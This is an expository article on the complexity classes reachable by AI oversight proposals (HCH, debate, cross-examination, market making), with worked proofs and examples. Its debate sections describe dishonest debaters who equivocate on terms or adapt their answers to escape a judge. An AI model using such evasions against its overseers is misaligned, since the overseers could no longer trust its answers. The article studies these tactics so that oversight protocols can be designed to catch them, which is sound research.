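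At time 0, H can read the answers from the input. To decide the original problem, H computes an upper limit on the machine's running time and asks for the state at that time. A machine that halts earlier stays in its final state.

For example, suppose a machine moves right along its input and flips each bit. It starts on 101, and after two steps the cells hold 011 and the head is over the third. To find the symbol just to the left of the head at time 2, H asks about time 1 and learns that the head was over a 0. Under the machine's rule, it then wrote 1 and moved right, so the answer is 1. The strategy in Hubinger's post would mistakenly return the old symbol, 0, and it also starts the machine on an empty tape instead of the input. The result still holds, since H can get the new symbol from the rule and the input from the original question. Yang and colleagues get both details right in their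 version, which numbers the cells from a fixed point and uses a separate question to find the position of the head.

If the machine runs for 2ᵐ steps, each time i can be written in about m binary digits. So can each cell position j, because the head moves at most one cell per step and H never needs to ask about a cell more than 2ᵐ places from where the head starts. The questions are short, and each answer is at most a state and a symbol. But a question about time i leads to questions about time i − 1, and so on down to 0, so the tree has about 2ᵐ levels, which is about 10³⁰ when m = 100.

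Halving does not remove these levels. A cell's symbol at time i depends on only a few facts about time i − 1, but it may depend on about i cells at time i/2, which is too many to ask about. If some cleverer strategy needed only polynomial depth for an EXP-complete problem, the depth-first program described above would solve that problem in polynomial memory, and PSPACE would equal EXP. Nobody has ruled this out, but few complexity theorists expect it.

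### Why trees that terminate cannot go beyond EXP

When a path can contain exponentially many copies of H, storing the whole path takes exponential memory. But a program allowed exponential time can store the answer to every possible question. If messages are at most L = p(n) bits long, there are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ possible questions. The program makes a table with a blank entry for each question and goes through it repeatedly. For each blank entry, it runs H on the question and takes the replies to H's subquestions from the table. If H needs a reply that is still blank, the program leaves the entry for a later pass. If H finishes, the program records the answer.

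Every pass before the last fills at least one entry, so there are at most about 2ᴸ⁺¹ passes, and each runs H at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ times. The total time is therefore exponential in a polynomial, which is within EXP. As long as the tree terminates, the answers fill in from the leaves up to the root. Yang and colleagues use such a table to prove the corresponding limit for a broad class of systems in which language models call tools, other models and themselves.

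The table helps because many of the questions repeat. In the tree for eight squarings, 3 of the 15 questions are repeats, including the question of where 81 leads in two steps. The questions about a Turing machine repeat far more often. Yang and colleagues calculate that their version may need up to about 4ᵀ calls for a machine that runs for T steps, where T is exponential in n. But the questions cover at most T times and about 2T cells, so the number of different questions grows only as T².

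The limit on message length also limits the depth of the tree. A question cannot appear below itself in a tree that terminates, because H would ask the same subquestions again and the branch would never end. So no path can be longer than the number of possible questions. Weak HCH therefore solves exactly the problems in EXP, provided that every branch ends. Strong HCH avoids this limit by using pointers.

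### Depth, message length and branching

A tree of copies of H can simulate the alternating machines of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, which is why one limit gives PSPACE and the other gives EXP. Each copy receives a complete description of the machine at one moment, works out the two possible next steps and asks whether each leads to acceptance. It combines the replies with "or" if the machine is in an existential state and with "and" if it is in a universal state. Each step of the machine adds one level to the tree, and each message has to hold the contents of the machine's memory, so the tree's depth corresponds to running time and the length of the messages to memory. Polynomial time on such a machine gives PSPACE, as in debate, while polynomial memory with no limit on time gives exactly EXP.

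Checkers on an N × N board is a more natural example. H can ask, "Can White force a win from this position within t moves?" On White's turn, H asks the same question with t − 1 for every position White can reach in one move, counting each jump as a separate move, and one "yes" is enough. On Black's turn, H does the same for Black's moves, and every answer must be "yes". The question stays short even when t is exponentially large, because t is written in binary. Weak HCH can therefore decide who wins in the EXP-complete version, where the number of turns has no polynomial limit. Debate can do so only if PSPACE = EXP.

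Yang and colleagues measured how much recursion shortens the text that a model has to read, using Go on a 4 × 4 board. They trained small models to reproduce an exact solver's search for a forced win. A model that wrote out the search as one text needed up to 16,356 tokens (units of text) in view at once. A recursive model, which put each position in a separate call, needed at most 54. The recursive model predicted every token correctly in 91.8% of new searches, compared with 73.4% for the other model. They then trained both models on short searches, which averaged 35 calls, and tested them on long ones, which averaged 316. Accuracy fell to 38.5% for the recursive model and 1.0% for the other.

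Depth adds less power when the tree does not branch. In Hubinger's first proof that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, H receives the machine's entire tape, carries out one step, and passes the resulting tape to a single further copy. This repeats until the machine halts, and the copies then pass the answer back up unchanged. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the research organisation Ought calls such a sequence iteration, because each copy only leaves notes for its successor. It distinguishes this from recursion, where copies call further copies.

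The chain can be exponentially long, because a program with polynomial memory may run for exponential time. The proof is valid because Hubinger's definition does not limit depth, but it does not show that polynomial depth is enough for PSPACE. A chain of polynomial length covers only polynomially many steps, so it solves only problems in P. The proof for polynomial depth needs a branching tree, as in halving or splitting on a variable. Lengthening the chain does not let it solve problems outside PSPACE, because each copy is finished once it has asked its question, and a program simulating the chain can discard that copy immediately.

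| Shape of the tree | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Constant depth | P |
| Chain of any length that terminates | PSPACE |
| Branching tree of polynomial depth | PSPACE |
| Branching tree of any depth that terminates | EXP |

Trees of constant depth stay within P because they contain only polynomially many copies of H, so a program can run them all. Yang and colleagues prove that two levels are enough for PSPACE, but their calls have no time limit. Unlike a polynomial-time H, their outer call can make exponentially many inner calls in succession, passing each one a summary of the work so far.

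### Trees compared with debate

With a fixed number of moves, debate is stronger than a tree with the same number of levels, unless P = NP. One message from Alice is enough to solve any problem in NP, but a tree with two levels can only solve problems in P. In debate, the training process searches for the best of exponentially many possible messages, while in a tree H has to organise the search through subquestions.

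Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday destination, assuming that H can compare any two places. In a debate, Alice names a place, Bob names a better one if he can, and H compares them. The debate takes two moves however many places there are. In a tree, H divides the list in half, asks for the best place in each half, and compares the replies. This takes ten halvings for 1,000 places and a hundred for 2¹⁰⁰ possible itineraries. The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so it stays polynomial, but M may need many more rounds of training before it answers correctly.

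This advantage disappears if amplification also trains a model to ask the questions. Irving and colleagues divide amplification into an Answerer, a Questioner that writes the subquestions, and a Checker that combines the replies. Normally the Questioner and Checker imitate a human. If developers instead reward the Questioner for exposing inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, it can suggest the better destination itself, as Bob does. This version of amplification is close to debate, and developers can also bring debate closer to amplification by training the debaters partly on statements written by people.

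As Christiano and colleagues explain, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion in amplification, while in debate a player defending a position on the original question answers it. A copy in the tree gains nothing by slanting its reply, but no opponent looks for its mistakes. According to Irving and colleagues, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, while ordinary amplification depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie with questions a human can think of.

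A commenter on Hubinger's first post found the amplification proofs less compelling than the original proof for debate. The amplification proofs simulate Turing machines, which the commenter did not expect any of these systems to do in practice. The proof for debate works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also a reason to expect debate to encourage honesty. This criticism is weaker for trees of polynomial depth, because a person might well split a list or try out the values of a variable. It is stronger for EXP because, although the questions can still be natural, as in checkers, M would have to be right at every one of exponentially many levels.

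### Scoring answers instead of imitating them

Two related proposals replace imitation with scores. In approval-based amplification, M answers a question and H scores the answer with M's help. The second proposal, recursive reward modelling, builds on reward modelling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it. In the recursive version, the user evaluates the agent's behaviour with the help of other agents trained in the same way.

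Hubinger shows that both proposals can reproduce imitative amplification. H computes H(q, M) and gives M's answer a higher score the closer it is to H(q, M). Only M(q) = H(q, M) earns the top score, so the optimal models are the same as under imitative amplification and both proposals access EXP. This argument requires H to compare two answers in polynomial time, which is possible because answers in weak HCH are short. For recursive reward modelling, Hubinger considers single-action tasks with a reward model that has learned to predict H's scores exactly. According to Hubinger, Leike and colleagues had proved only that recursive reward modelling accesses NP.

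## How cross-examination extends debate to NEXP

Cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question earlier copies of the opponent, grew out of experiments with human debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates held at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful reasoning but little calculation. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

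Debates in free text did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, or pretend not to understand it, and change the subject. The team then tried a recursive format, much like the prime-counting game. In each round the debaters support their positions with a few short claims, and one disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last and narrowest round. Dishonest debaters used a different trick in this format.

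### Claims that change their meaning

In one problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. Whether each step holds depends on what "the iceberg" means.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would that make the water spill over? |
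|---|---|---|
| Ice and trapped air | No | Yes |
| Ice only | Yes | No |

Neither meaning supports both steps. But the dishonest debater can claim to have meant only the ice if the honest debater attacks the first step, and both the ice and the air if the honest debater attacks the second.

If "displacement" had only two meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent meant. But it might also refer to weight instead of volume, or to air as well as water, and even "weight" has two meanings here because the surrounding air slightly supports the iceberg. Each question uses up part of the debate, and the answer may also be ambiguous. The judge cannot rule against anyone who is vague, because nobody can be precise about unfamiliar concepts in 250 characters.

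Barnes and colleagues give a formal version of the problem. In the halving game, Alice wrote out the program's state at the midpoint, and Bob disputed one of the halves. Suppose the program runs for 2ⁿ steps and its state is longer than the transcript. Alice can then only describe the midpoint, perhaps with a 100-bit summary of a 2¹⁰⁰-bit state, and a vast number of states fit her summary. Suppose she falsely claims that the program goes from X through Y to Z. She can take Y to be a state that X leads to if Bob disputes the first half, and a state that leads to Z if he disputes the second. No single state does both, but Bob cannot show this by picking a half.

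In the first round, Bob can still work out which half to dispute, because the input fixes the starting state and therefore the true midpoint. He finds a bit where the true midpoint differs from the one Alice needs for her false ending, and asks her for it. If she gives the true bit, he disputes the second half, and otherwise the first. (Barnes and colleagues assume that only one midpoint leads to Alice's ending, which is true if the program can also run backwards.) A few rounds later, the ends of the disputed stretch, X and Z, are vague descriptions too, like the midpoint Y. Exponentially many readings of Y may then fit some reading of X, and exponentially many others some reading of Z, so Bob cannot determine which half to dispute with a polynomial number of questions.

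This is how the PSPACE limit affects the players. Every problem in EXP has a program of this kind, so if Bob could always expose the lie, ordinary debate would solve all of EXP, and PSPACE would equal EXP.

### Questioning frozen copies

Under the new rule, a debater may pick any earlier statement by the opponent and ask about it in up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, frozen just after making that statement, replies in up to 200 characters. The copy does not know what has happened in the debate since then, or what other copies have answered. The questioner may put the same question to several copies, say ten, and choose which reply to show the judge. The judge does not see the rest of the questioning. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for something else, a game where one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step.)

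In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy has to answer without knowing which step the honest debater will attack. If it usually replies "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it usually replies "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. Either way, the honest debater can show the judge the reply. A copy might also refuse to choose. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater could then rephrase the question or show the judge that the opponent is being evasive. However, they expect that any strategy that defeats cross-examination will probably involve such evasion.

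Another example involves prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10, but the dishonest debater claims five, two of them "between 5 and 10", by counting 5 in both the lower and upper ranges. When the honest debater asks a copy to define "between" with inequality signs, it defines the range as above 5 and up to 10, which contains only one prime, 7. If it had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two ranges overlap, so their counts cannot be added.

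Freezing a language model is easy because one can rerun the same model on the transcript up to the chosen point. Barnes and colleagues suggest two substitutes for freezing a human debater.

- *Backtracking.* If a debater gets an answer that they did not expect, both players return to the round that the question was about. The opponent settles on an answer, and they replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each player has been able to predict the other's answers, as if both had committed to them in advance. A player who is losing could backtrack for ever, so the method depends on good faith.
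- *Teams of two.* Debaters A and B each have a partner, A* and B*, who waits outside. If A suspects that B has adapted an answer to the state of the debate, B* reads the debate only up to the earlier point and answers the same question. A* then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which came from B*. A correct guess wins the debate for A's team.

The team had not tested the second method. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning should challenge the opponent, even without reason for suspicion. Another suggestion was to ask B and B* a yes-or-no question and make their side lose if their answers differ. But the two could agree to answer "yes" to everything, and A could ask something so obscure that even honest partners might disagree.

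### Why this is enough for NEXP

Barnes and colleagues link to a separate document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*, for the full proof. The argument is simplest for Succinct-SAT, the NEXP-complete problem in which a small circuit describes an exponentially large formula. Suppose each clause contains at most three variables. Alice claims that some assignment satisfies the formula, and Bob claims that none does.

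1. The rules freeze Alice's state at the start.
2. Bob names a clause by its number, and the judge runs the circuit to see what the clause is.
3. For each variable in the clause, Bob asks up to k copies of the frozen Alice, "What is the value of this variable?" He shows the judge one reply for each variable.
4. The judge puts these values into the clause. Alice wins if the clause is true, and Bob wins if it is false.

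If the formula is satisfiable, Alice chooses a satisfying assignment before the freeze, and all her copies answer from it. Every clause is then true, so she wins whatever Bob does.

Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. Each copy receives only the number of a variable, so its reply cannot depend on which clause Bob has named. If the copies always give the same reply to the same question, their replies define a complete assignment, though it is exponentially large and nobody writes it down. At least one clause must be false under this assignment. Bob can predict the replies and has unlimited computing power, so he can find such a clause and name it, and the copies then give the values that make it false.

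Alice might try to avoid losing by having her copies answer at random. In that case, Bob writes the more likely reply to each question into the table, or either one if they are equally likely. Some clause is still false under this table, and he names it. For each variable in the clause, each copy gives the reply in the table with probability at least 1/2, so all k copies fail to give it with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. The clause has three variables, so Bob loses with probability at most 3/2ᵏ, which is about three in a million for k = 20.

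If the formula has 2¹⁰⁰ variables, Alice's table has about 10³⁰ entries, but the judge reads only a clause number of a few hundred bits and three replies. The judge can translate any other problem in NEXP into Succinct-SAT, but some problems don't need this translation. In the earlier tiling problem, for example, each copy of Alice can name the tile at one position on the floor, and Bob can name two neighbouring positions where the edges do not match.

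Barnes and colleagues sketch the argument for a long computation instead. Alice's copies define a table of every bit of every intermediate state, so Bob knows which half to dispute at each halving. When one step is left, Alice must state the few bits it involves. If they agree with the table, the step breaks the program's rules. If a bit differs, Bob asks copies from the start of the debate for it until one contradicts her. The halving is not strictly necessary, because Bob could use the table to name the faulty step straight away.

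Weak HCH also relies on short questions about single cells of an enormous table, but it works only if earlier cells determine later ones. A satisfying assignment may involve choices that nothing determines. Debate training rewards Alice for finding consistent choices and Bob for finding an inconsistency in them.

### An example with eight entries

The earlier example of Succinct-SAT had four variables in a ring, each different from its neighbours. This one has eight variables, x₀ to x₇. Each must again differ from the next, except that x₇ must equal x₀. The circuit now takes a three-bit number i and a bit b, and it produces 16 clauses, two for each pair. The formula is unsatisfiable because the value must flip seven times from x₀ to x₇, which makes x₇ the opposite of x₀.

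Suppose Alice claims that the formula is satisfiable, and that her copies answer from this table:

| Variable | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The only mistake is that x₃ and x₄ are equal. Bob names the clause with i = 3 and b = 1, and the judge runs the circuit and gets (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄). One copy says x₃ is 1 and another says x₄ is 1, which makes the clause false. Bob wins after the judge has seen two of the eight entries.

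Without frozen copies, Alice would win this game. If she knew that Bob had named this clause, she could say that x₃ is 1 and x₄ is 0. If he had named a clause about x₄ and x₅, she could say that x₄ is 1 and x₅ is 0. Each clause is easy to satisfy on its own, so she could change the value of x₄ to suit the question. Hiding the clause from her would not help as long as she remembered her own replies. If she were asked for x₄ first, she could say 0, then say 1 for whichever neighbour came next.

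Randomness does not help Alice either. Suppose that each copy answers x₄ = 1 with probability 60% and x₄ = 0 otherwise. Bob names the same clause and asks ten copies for x₄. The probability that all ten answer 0 is only about 1 in 10,000. If Alice lowers the probability of a 1 to 40%, the more likely value of x₄ becomes 0, which differs from x₃ but equals x₅. This only moves the mistake one place along the ring, and Bob names the clause (x₄ ∨ x₅) instead.

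### What the proof assumes about the players

The copies must not learn from each other or from anything that happens after the freeze. Their conversations must therefore be separate, and Bob must word his question the same way whatever he plans to do with the reply. If he asked, "What is x₄, given that I am disputing the pair x₃ and x₄?", a copy could avoid being caught by replying 0.

Bob must also be able to predict the replies. Suppose that Alice chooses her table before the freeze and Bob cannot see it. In the ring, 16 tables have exactly one mistake, and each makes a different one of the 16 clauses false. If Alice picks one of these at random, any clause that Bob names is false with probability only 1/16. In the ring, he could first locate the mistake by questioning copies. In the table above, x₀ and x₄ should be equal but are not, so the mistake lies between them. Asking for x₂ and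 then x₃ narrows it down to x₃ and x₄. Formulas in general have no such regular structure, so Bob might be looking for one false clause among 2¹⁰⁰ without any guide.

Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the debaters are copies of one model, so each knows everything the other knows. A commenter objected that if two copies raced to solve separate puzzles, neither would learn anything about the other's puzzle. A respondent proposed that the debaters share activations (the values a network computes as it runs) as well as weights, which would make them more like two outputs of a single running model, but admitted to being fairly uncertain about such details.

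The players also need enormous computing power. Alice may have to find a satisfying assignment with 10³⁰ entries to defend a true "yes", and Bob has to find a mistake in a table of that size to refute a false "yes". Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that real debaters will be limited, and that a dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument too long for either side to understand.

Finally, an honest player must never make a mistake. Bob may ask ten copies of Alice and show the judge only the reply that suits him. This does no harm if the copies always agree. But if each copy of an honest Alice made a mistake 5% of the time, Bob would find at least one wrong reply among ten with probability about 40%. The judge could ask to see all ten replies, which would distinguish an occasional mistake from a deliberate mixture of answers, but the judge would then have more to read.

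### Questioning one side or both

The proof shows that debate with cross-examination solves every problem in NEXP, and Hubinger lists it under NEXP in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. Whether it can also solve problems outside NEXP depends on who may question whom.

Suppose Bob, who argues for "no", may question copies of Alice, but she may not question copies of him. To show that such a debate cannot go beyond NEXP, we need an exponentially long proof that Alice wins, and a way to check it in exponential time. The proof is her complete strategy, a table with her reply to every question in every possible situation. A situation and a question together have polynomial length, at most L bits, so the table has fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ entries. The checking program goes through every possible sequence of moves by Bob, looks up Alice's replies, and runs the judge on the result. It accepts if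 Alice wins every time. There are only exponentially many sequences, so the check takes exponential time.

If Alice's copies answer at random, the table lists the probability of each reply, rounded to polynomially many digits. The program then works backwards from the end of the game to find Bob's best chance of winning. The rounding doesn't change the outcome as long as Alice's chances on yes-instances and no-instances differ clearly. So one-sided questioning gives exactly NEXP.

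Barnes and colleagues let both debaters ask questions, which adds coNEXP, the class of problems whose no-answers have exponentially long proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is deciding whether a formula described by a small circuit is unsatisfiable. Alice claims that it is, and Bob claims that it has a satisfying assignment. The judge lets Alice name a clause and question copies of Bob. The proof is the same as before with the roles reversed.

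Two-sided cross-examination therefore solves every problem in NEXP and every problem in coNEXP. If it solved exactly the problems in NEXP, then coNEXP would lie inside NEXP and the two classes would be equal. Few complexity theorists expect this, but proving that the classes differ would also prove P ≠ NP, a major open problem. This is because P = NP would imply NP = coNP, and padding the inputs to exponential length would extend that equality to NEXP and coNEXP.

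The upper bound fails for two-sided questioning because Bob's copies also have to commit to their replies. The same copy must give the same reply wherever the question comes up, so the checking program can no longer try his replies one sequence at a time. It would have to try all of Bob's possible tables, and there are doubly exponentially many.

### Games with forgetful players

Asking ten copies of Alice is the same as asking one Alice who forgets each question as soon as she has answered it. Game theorists had already studied this kind of forgetting, which they call *imperfect recall*. A player who remembers everything but cannot see all the moves has *imperfect information*. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) examines how these two limitations affect which problems a polynomial-time referee can solve with the help of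 two opposing players of unlimited computational power. The referee passes messages between the players and may withhold some of them.

*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys the answers, including later ones by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian. In the table, Alice again argues for "yes" and Bob for "no".

| What the players see and remember | Problems solved |
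|---|---|
| Both see and remember everything | PSPACE |
| Both remember everything but cannot see all messages, one round | PSPACE |
| The same, polynomially many rounds | EXP |
| Only Alice forgets | NEXP |
| Only Bob forgets | coNEXP |
| Both forget | at least NEXP and coNEXP |

The first row is ordinary debate, and the rows where one player forgets match one-sided cross-examination. The results for one forgetful player hold both when Alice wins with probability at least 2/3 on yes-instances and at most 1/3 on no-instances, and when only a threshold at 1/2 separates the two.

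Unlike in the proof above, the players in these games may keep secrets. Each chooses a complete strategy at random before the game starts, and the opponent knows the probabilities but not the choice. A forgetful Alice can therefore hide her table from Bob, and he may have no way to find a mistake in it. The class is still NEXP, because the referee can ignore Bob, treat Alice as several provers who cannot communicate, and rely on the theorem MIP = NEXP.

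The upper bound also needs an extra step, because Alice may be choosing among doubly exponentially many tables, too many to list in an exponential-length proof. But if we draw exponentially many tables at random from her mixture, choosing among those does almost as well as the full mixture against every strategy of Bob's. The proof can list this sample instead.

Complexity theorists call the games in the EXP result refereed games. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo with the upper bound and Feige and Kilian with the matching lower bound. The upper bound comes from an algorithm that finds the best strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, if both players remember everything. Since the tree is exponentially large, this takes exponential time. So if NEXP is larger than EXP, hiding messages from the debaters cannot replace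 questioning separate copies.

When both players forget, the exact class is unknown. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, describes such games as contests between two teams whose members cannot talk to each other, and states the bounds that Feigenbaum and colleagues proved:

EXPᴺᴾ ⊆ two forgetful players ⊆ Σ₂ᴱˣᴾ ∩ Π₂ᴱˣᴾ.

The lower bound, EXPᴺᴾ, contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time with an NP oracle. It contains NEXP and coNEXP because the program can send the oracle exponentially long queries. Σ₂ᴱˣᴾ contains the problems of the form "is there a table A such that, for every table B, the pair passes an exponential-time check?" Π₂ᴱˣᴾ contains those of the form "for every table A, is there a table B such that the pair passes the check?"

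Debaters without secrets might be able to solve harder problems, because the rules of cross-examination let the judge question copies from different moments. Suppose Alice fixes a table A, and Bob can inspect her frozen state before he fixes a table B. Alice then inspects his state and fixes a third table, which records every step of the exponential-time check on A and B. Bob names an entry in the third table that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it by questioning the relevant copies. This game solves every problem in Σ₂ᴱˣᴾ, and each further exchange of tables adds another level of the exponential hierarchy. This is impossible in the games of Feigenbaum and colleagues, because Bob has to choose his table without seeing Alice's.

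## Pointers to text too long to read

Weak HCH and cross-examination handle enormous tables through questions about one entry at a time. Each question has to specify its entry in writing, so a table can have at most exponentially many entries. Pointers remove this limit. A pointer is a short reference to a piece of text, which may contain more pointers. The judge H can pass a pointer on without reading the text it refers to, or follow it and see only that piece.

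Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. A person with 15 minutes could not even read the task if the list were written out in full. With pointers, the person sees the first item and a pointer to the rest. A book can be shown the same way, as a few sentences followed by a pointer to what comes next. If the person replies without opening a pointer, the reply doesn't depend on the text it points to, so a system can store the reply and reuse it when only that text differs.

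In this scheme, the text behind a pointer never changes. To edit a document, a person writes a new one that points to the unchanged parts of the old one. If the text could change, one person's edit could disrupt the work of others in the tree who rely on it.

### One person for each step

Strong HCH is the tree of humans with pointers added to the messages. Ought also traces the idea of pointers to people back to strong HCH. These let H send a follow-up question to any earlier state of a copy, much as a debater questions frozen copies in cross-examination. The complexity result requires only pointers to text.

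The proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* adapts the chain in which each copy of H carries out one step of a Turing machine. In weak HCH, each message had to contain the whole tape. Here it contains the original question, the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the nearest cell on each side. Each of those cells has a pointer to the next cell out, and so on.

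Suppose the rule is to write a symbol and move right. The copy puts the new symbol at the front of the left-hand list, followed by the old left pointer. It then opens the right pointer, which gives it the symbol now under the head and a pointer to the remaining cells. An empty pointer stands for blank tape. The copy sends the new message to another copy and repeats that copy's reply.

For the earlier machine, which moves right along 101 and flips each bit, the lists are as follows, with the nearest cell first.

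| Steps done | Left list | Under the head | Right list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | empty |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | blank | empty |

Each copy reads the symbol under the head and opens one pointer, so its work does not depend on the length of the tape. Ought and Hubinger describe the tape as a doubly linked list, in which every cell points to both its neighbours. If text cannot change, rewriting one cell means rewriting its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on along the tape. Storing the tape as two lists that lead away from the head, one in each direction, avoids this.

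Apart from copying the question, each step takes constant time, and nothing limits the length of the tape. Strong HCH can therefore run any program that halts, and so solve every problem in R. It can do this without a branching tree, whereas a chain in plain text solves only problems in PSPACE. The argument that weak HCH stays within EXP does not apply here, because it relies on there being only exponentially many different messages, and with pointers two messages can look identical but lead to different text.

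If every branch ends, strong HCH cannot go beyond R, because a program can run all the copies one after another and store everything they write.

### Programs that may never halt

The proof works backwards from the step at which the machine halts, so the machine must halt on every instance. Such a machine exists for every problem in R, but not for every problem in RE.

If H uses the same strategy for the halting problem and the program never halts, every copy repeats the next copy's answer. Both "yes" and "no" then satisfy M(q) = H(q, M), so an optimal model could be wrong.

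A small change to the strategy leaves only one solution. Each copy now replies with either "never" or a list of marks, one for each step left before the program halts. A copy at the halting step returns an empty list. Any other copy adds one mark to the list it receives, or repeats "never". If the program runs forever, each list would have to be one mark longer than the next, without end, which is impossible for finite lists, so only "never" satisfies the equation.

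Taken literally, Hubinger's definition lets strong HCH access the halting problem, because it puts no limit on the power of M. But no program solves the halting problem, so no training process could produce such an M. The limit of R applies to trees in which every branch ends.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training two models, M and Adv, with one judge, H. Given a yes-or-no question, M predicts the probability that H will answer "yes". Adv then writes an argument meant to change M's prediction as much as possible, and M predicts again given the argument. This repeats until the predictions settle. H then reads all the arguments and answers. Training rewards M for predicting this answer at every step, and Adv for how far each argument moved the prediction. After training, the developers keep M and discard Adv.

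The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose a share that pays $1 if H answers "yes" costs 60 cents, and a share in "no" costs 40. A trader with an argument that will raise the probability to 90% can buy "yes" shares for an expected profit of 50%. A trader whose argument will lower it to 30% can make 75% on "no" shares. If nobody can profit this way, the price reflects every argument anyone could make. The price is still only a prediction of what H will believe, which may be false. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models, which trade on a shared probability as they present evidence.

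Each model must be myopic, meaning that it maximizes only its reward for the current step. Otherwise, Adv could get more total reward by releasing its information in tiny pieces. For this reason, Christiano had rejected a similar proposal by Katja Grace to pay a liar for changing one's mind.

A commenter argued that market making reaches only NP. In debate, the human (H) only has to decide which of two arguments is better, but in market making H has to work out the right answer from the arguments. Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of N numbers. Debaters can settle this in about log N rounds, as in the prime-counting game. In market making, H has no reason to believe what the adversary (Adv) says about the sum of half the list, so the arguments would have to cover all N numbers.

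Hubinger's solution was to let Adv quote M's predictions on other questions. H considers only two kinds of argument about a sum. For a list with one number, Adv can give that number as the sum. For a longer list, Adv can quote M's predictions for the sums of the two halves and add them.

Suppose M is summing the list 3, 5, 2, 7. If it predicts 8 for the first half and 9 for the second but 16 for the whole list, Adv can point out that 8 + 9 = 17 and collect a reward. M can prevent this only by predicting 17. By the same reasoning, M must be right about the halves because it must be right about single numbers. Once all its predictions are right, no argument can earn Adv a reward, and M gives the correct sum before Adv makes any argument.

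### From sums to Turing machines

The same method works for a Turing machine. To reach EXP without pointers, M answers the same two kinds of question about single cells as in the proof for weak HCH. H accepts an answer only if Adv derives it from the machine's rule and M's predictions for the previous step. This differs from the amplification version in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger's follow-up post, only in the opening question. Adv names a time at which the machine halts, and H compares this with M's prediction for that time, whereas in the amplification version H calculates an upper limit on the running time.

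With pointers, the questions have the same form as the messages in strong HCH. H again listens to only two kinds of argument:

- The answer is "accept" because the machine's next step takes it to an accepting state.
- The answer is "accept" because the next step leads to a certain new state and tape, and M predicts "accept" from there.

The arguments for "reject" are the same with "accept" and "reject" swapped. H can check a single step, so M has to be right when the machine is one step from halting, then when it is two steps away, and so on. This gives every problem in R.

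Both proofs require each argument to rest on a simpler question. If H allows other arguments, M's errors can support each other. In the commenter's example, a model gives 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2, and Adv can justify each by quoting the other. Amplification can fail in the same way, but in debate an opponent can at least point out a circular argument that fits in the transcript.

It is also unclear whether training would settle on the right answers. Suppose H wants to know how many of N coins landed heads, and estimates this as the heads seen so far plus half the number of coins not yet seen. Each coin that Adv reveals moves the estimate up or down by 0.5. If M always predicted the true number, Adv would get no reward, so Adv does better to reveal random coins some of the time to keep M from doing so. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic Adv would take M's current predictions as given and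 ignore how its own behavior affects M's training. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce such a model.

Another commenter asked about questions that take people centuries to settle, and gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger answered that M's behaviour on questions harder than any in its training depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet.

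### Two debaters and an unbounded table

Hubinger also tried to extend ordinary debate to RE by the same kind of induction, but the proof failed because it covered only debates short enough for H to judge. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original debate proposal, lists a version that does reach RE. In that version, the debaters can commit to a two-dimensional table of any size and share pointers to its entries, and the judge can verify a move from one entry to the next in either direction.

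Suppose Alice claims that a program halts and Bob claims that it does not. Alice commits to a table of the whole run, with one row for each step and one column for each cell of the tape. Each entry gives the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. The first row must match the input, and the last must contain a halting state. Each entry below the first row must follow from the three entries above it by the machine's transition rule. Bob gives the judge a pointer to an entry he says is wrong, and the judge checks it by reading those three entries and applying the rule.

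In the bit-flipping example, suppose Alice's last row gives the result as 011 instead of 010. Bob points to the third cell. The judge looks one row up and finds the head over a 1, which the machine must change to 0, so Bob wins.

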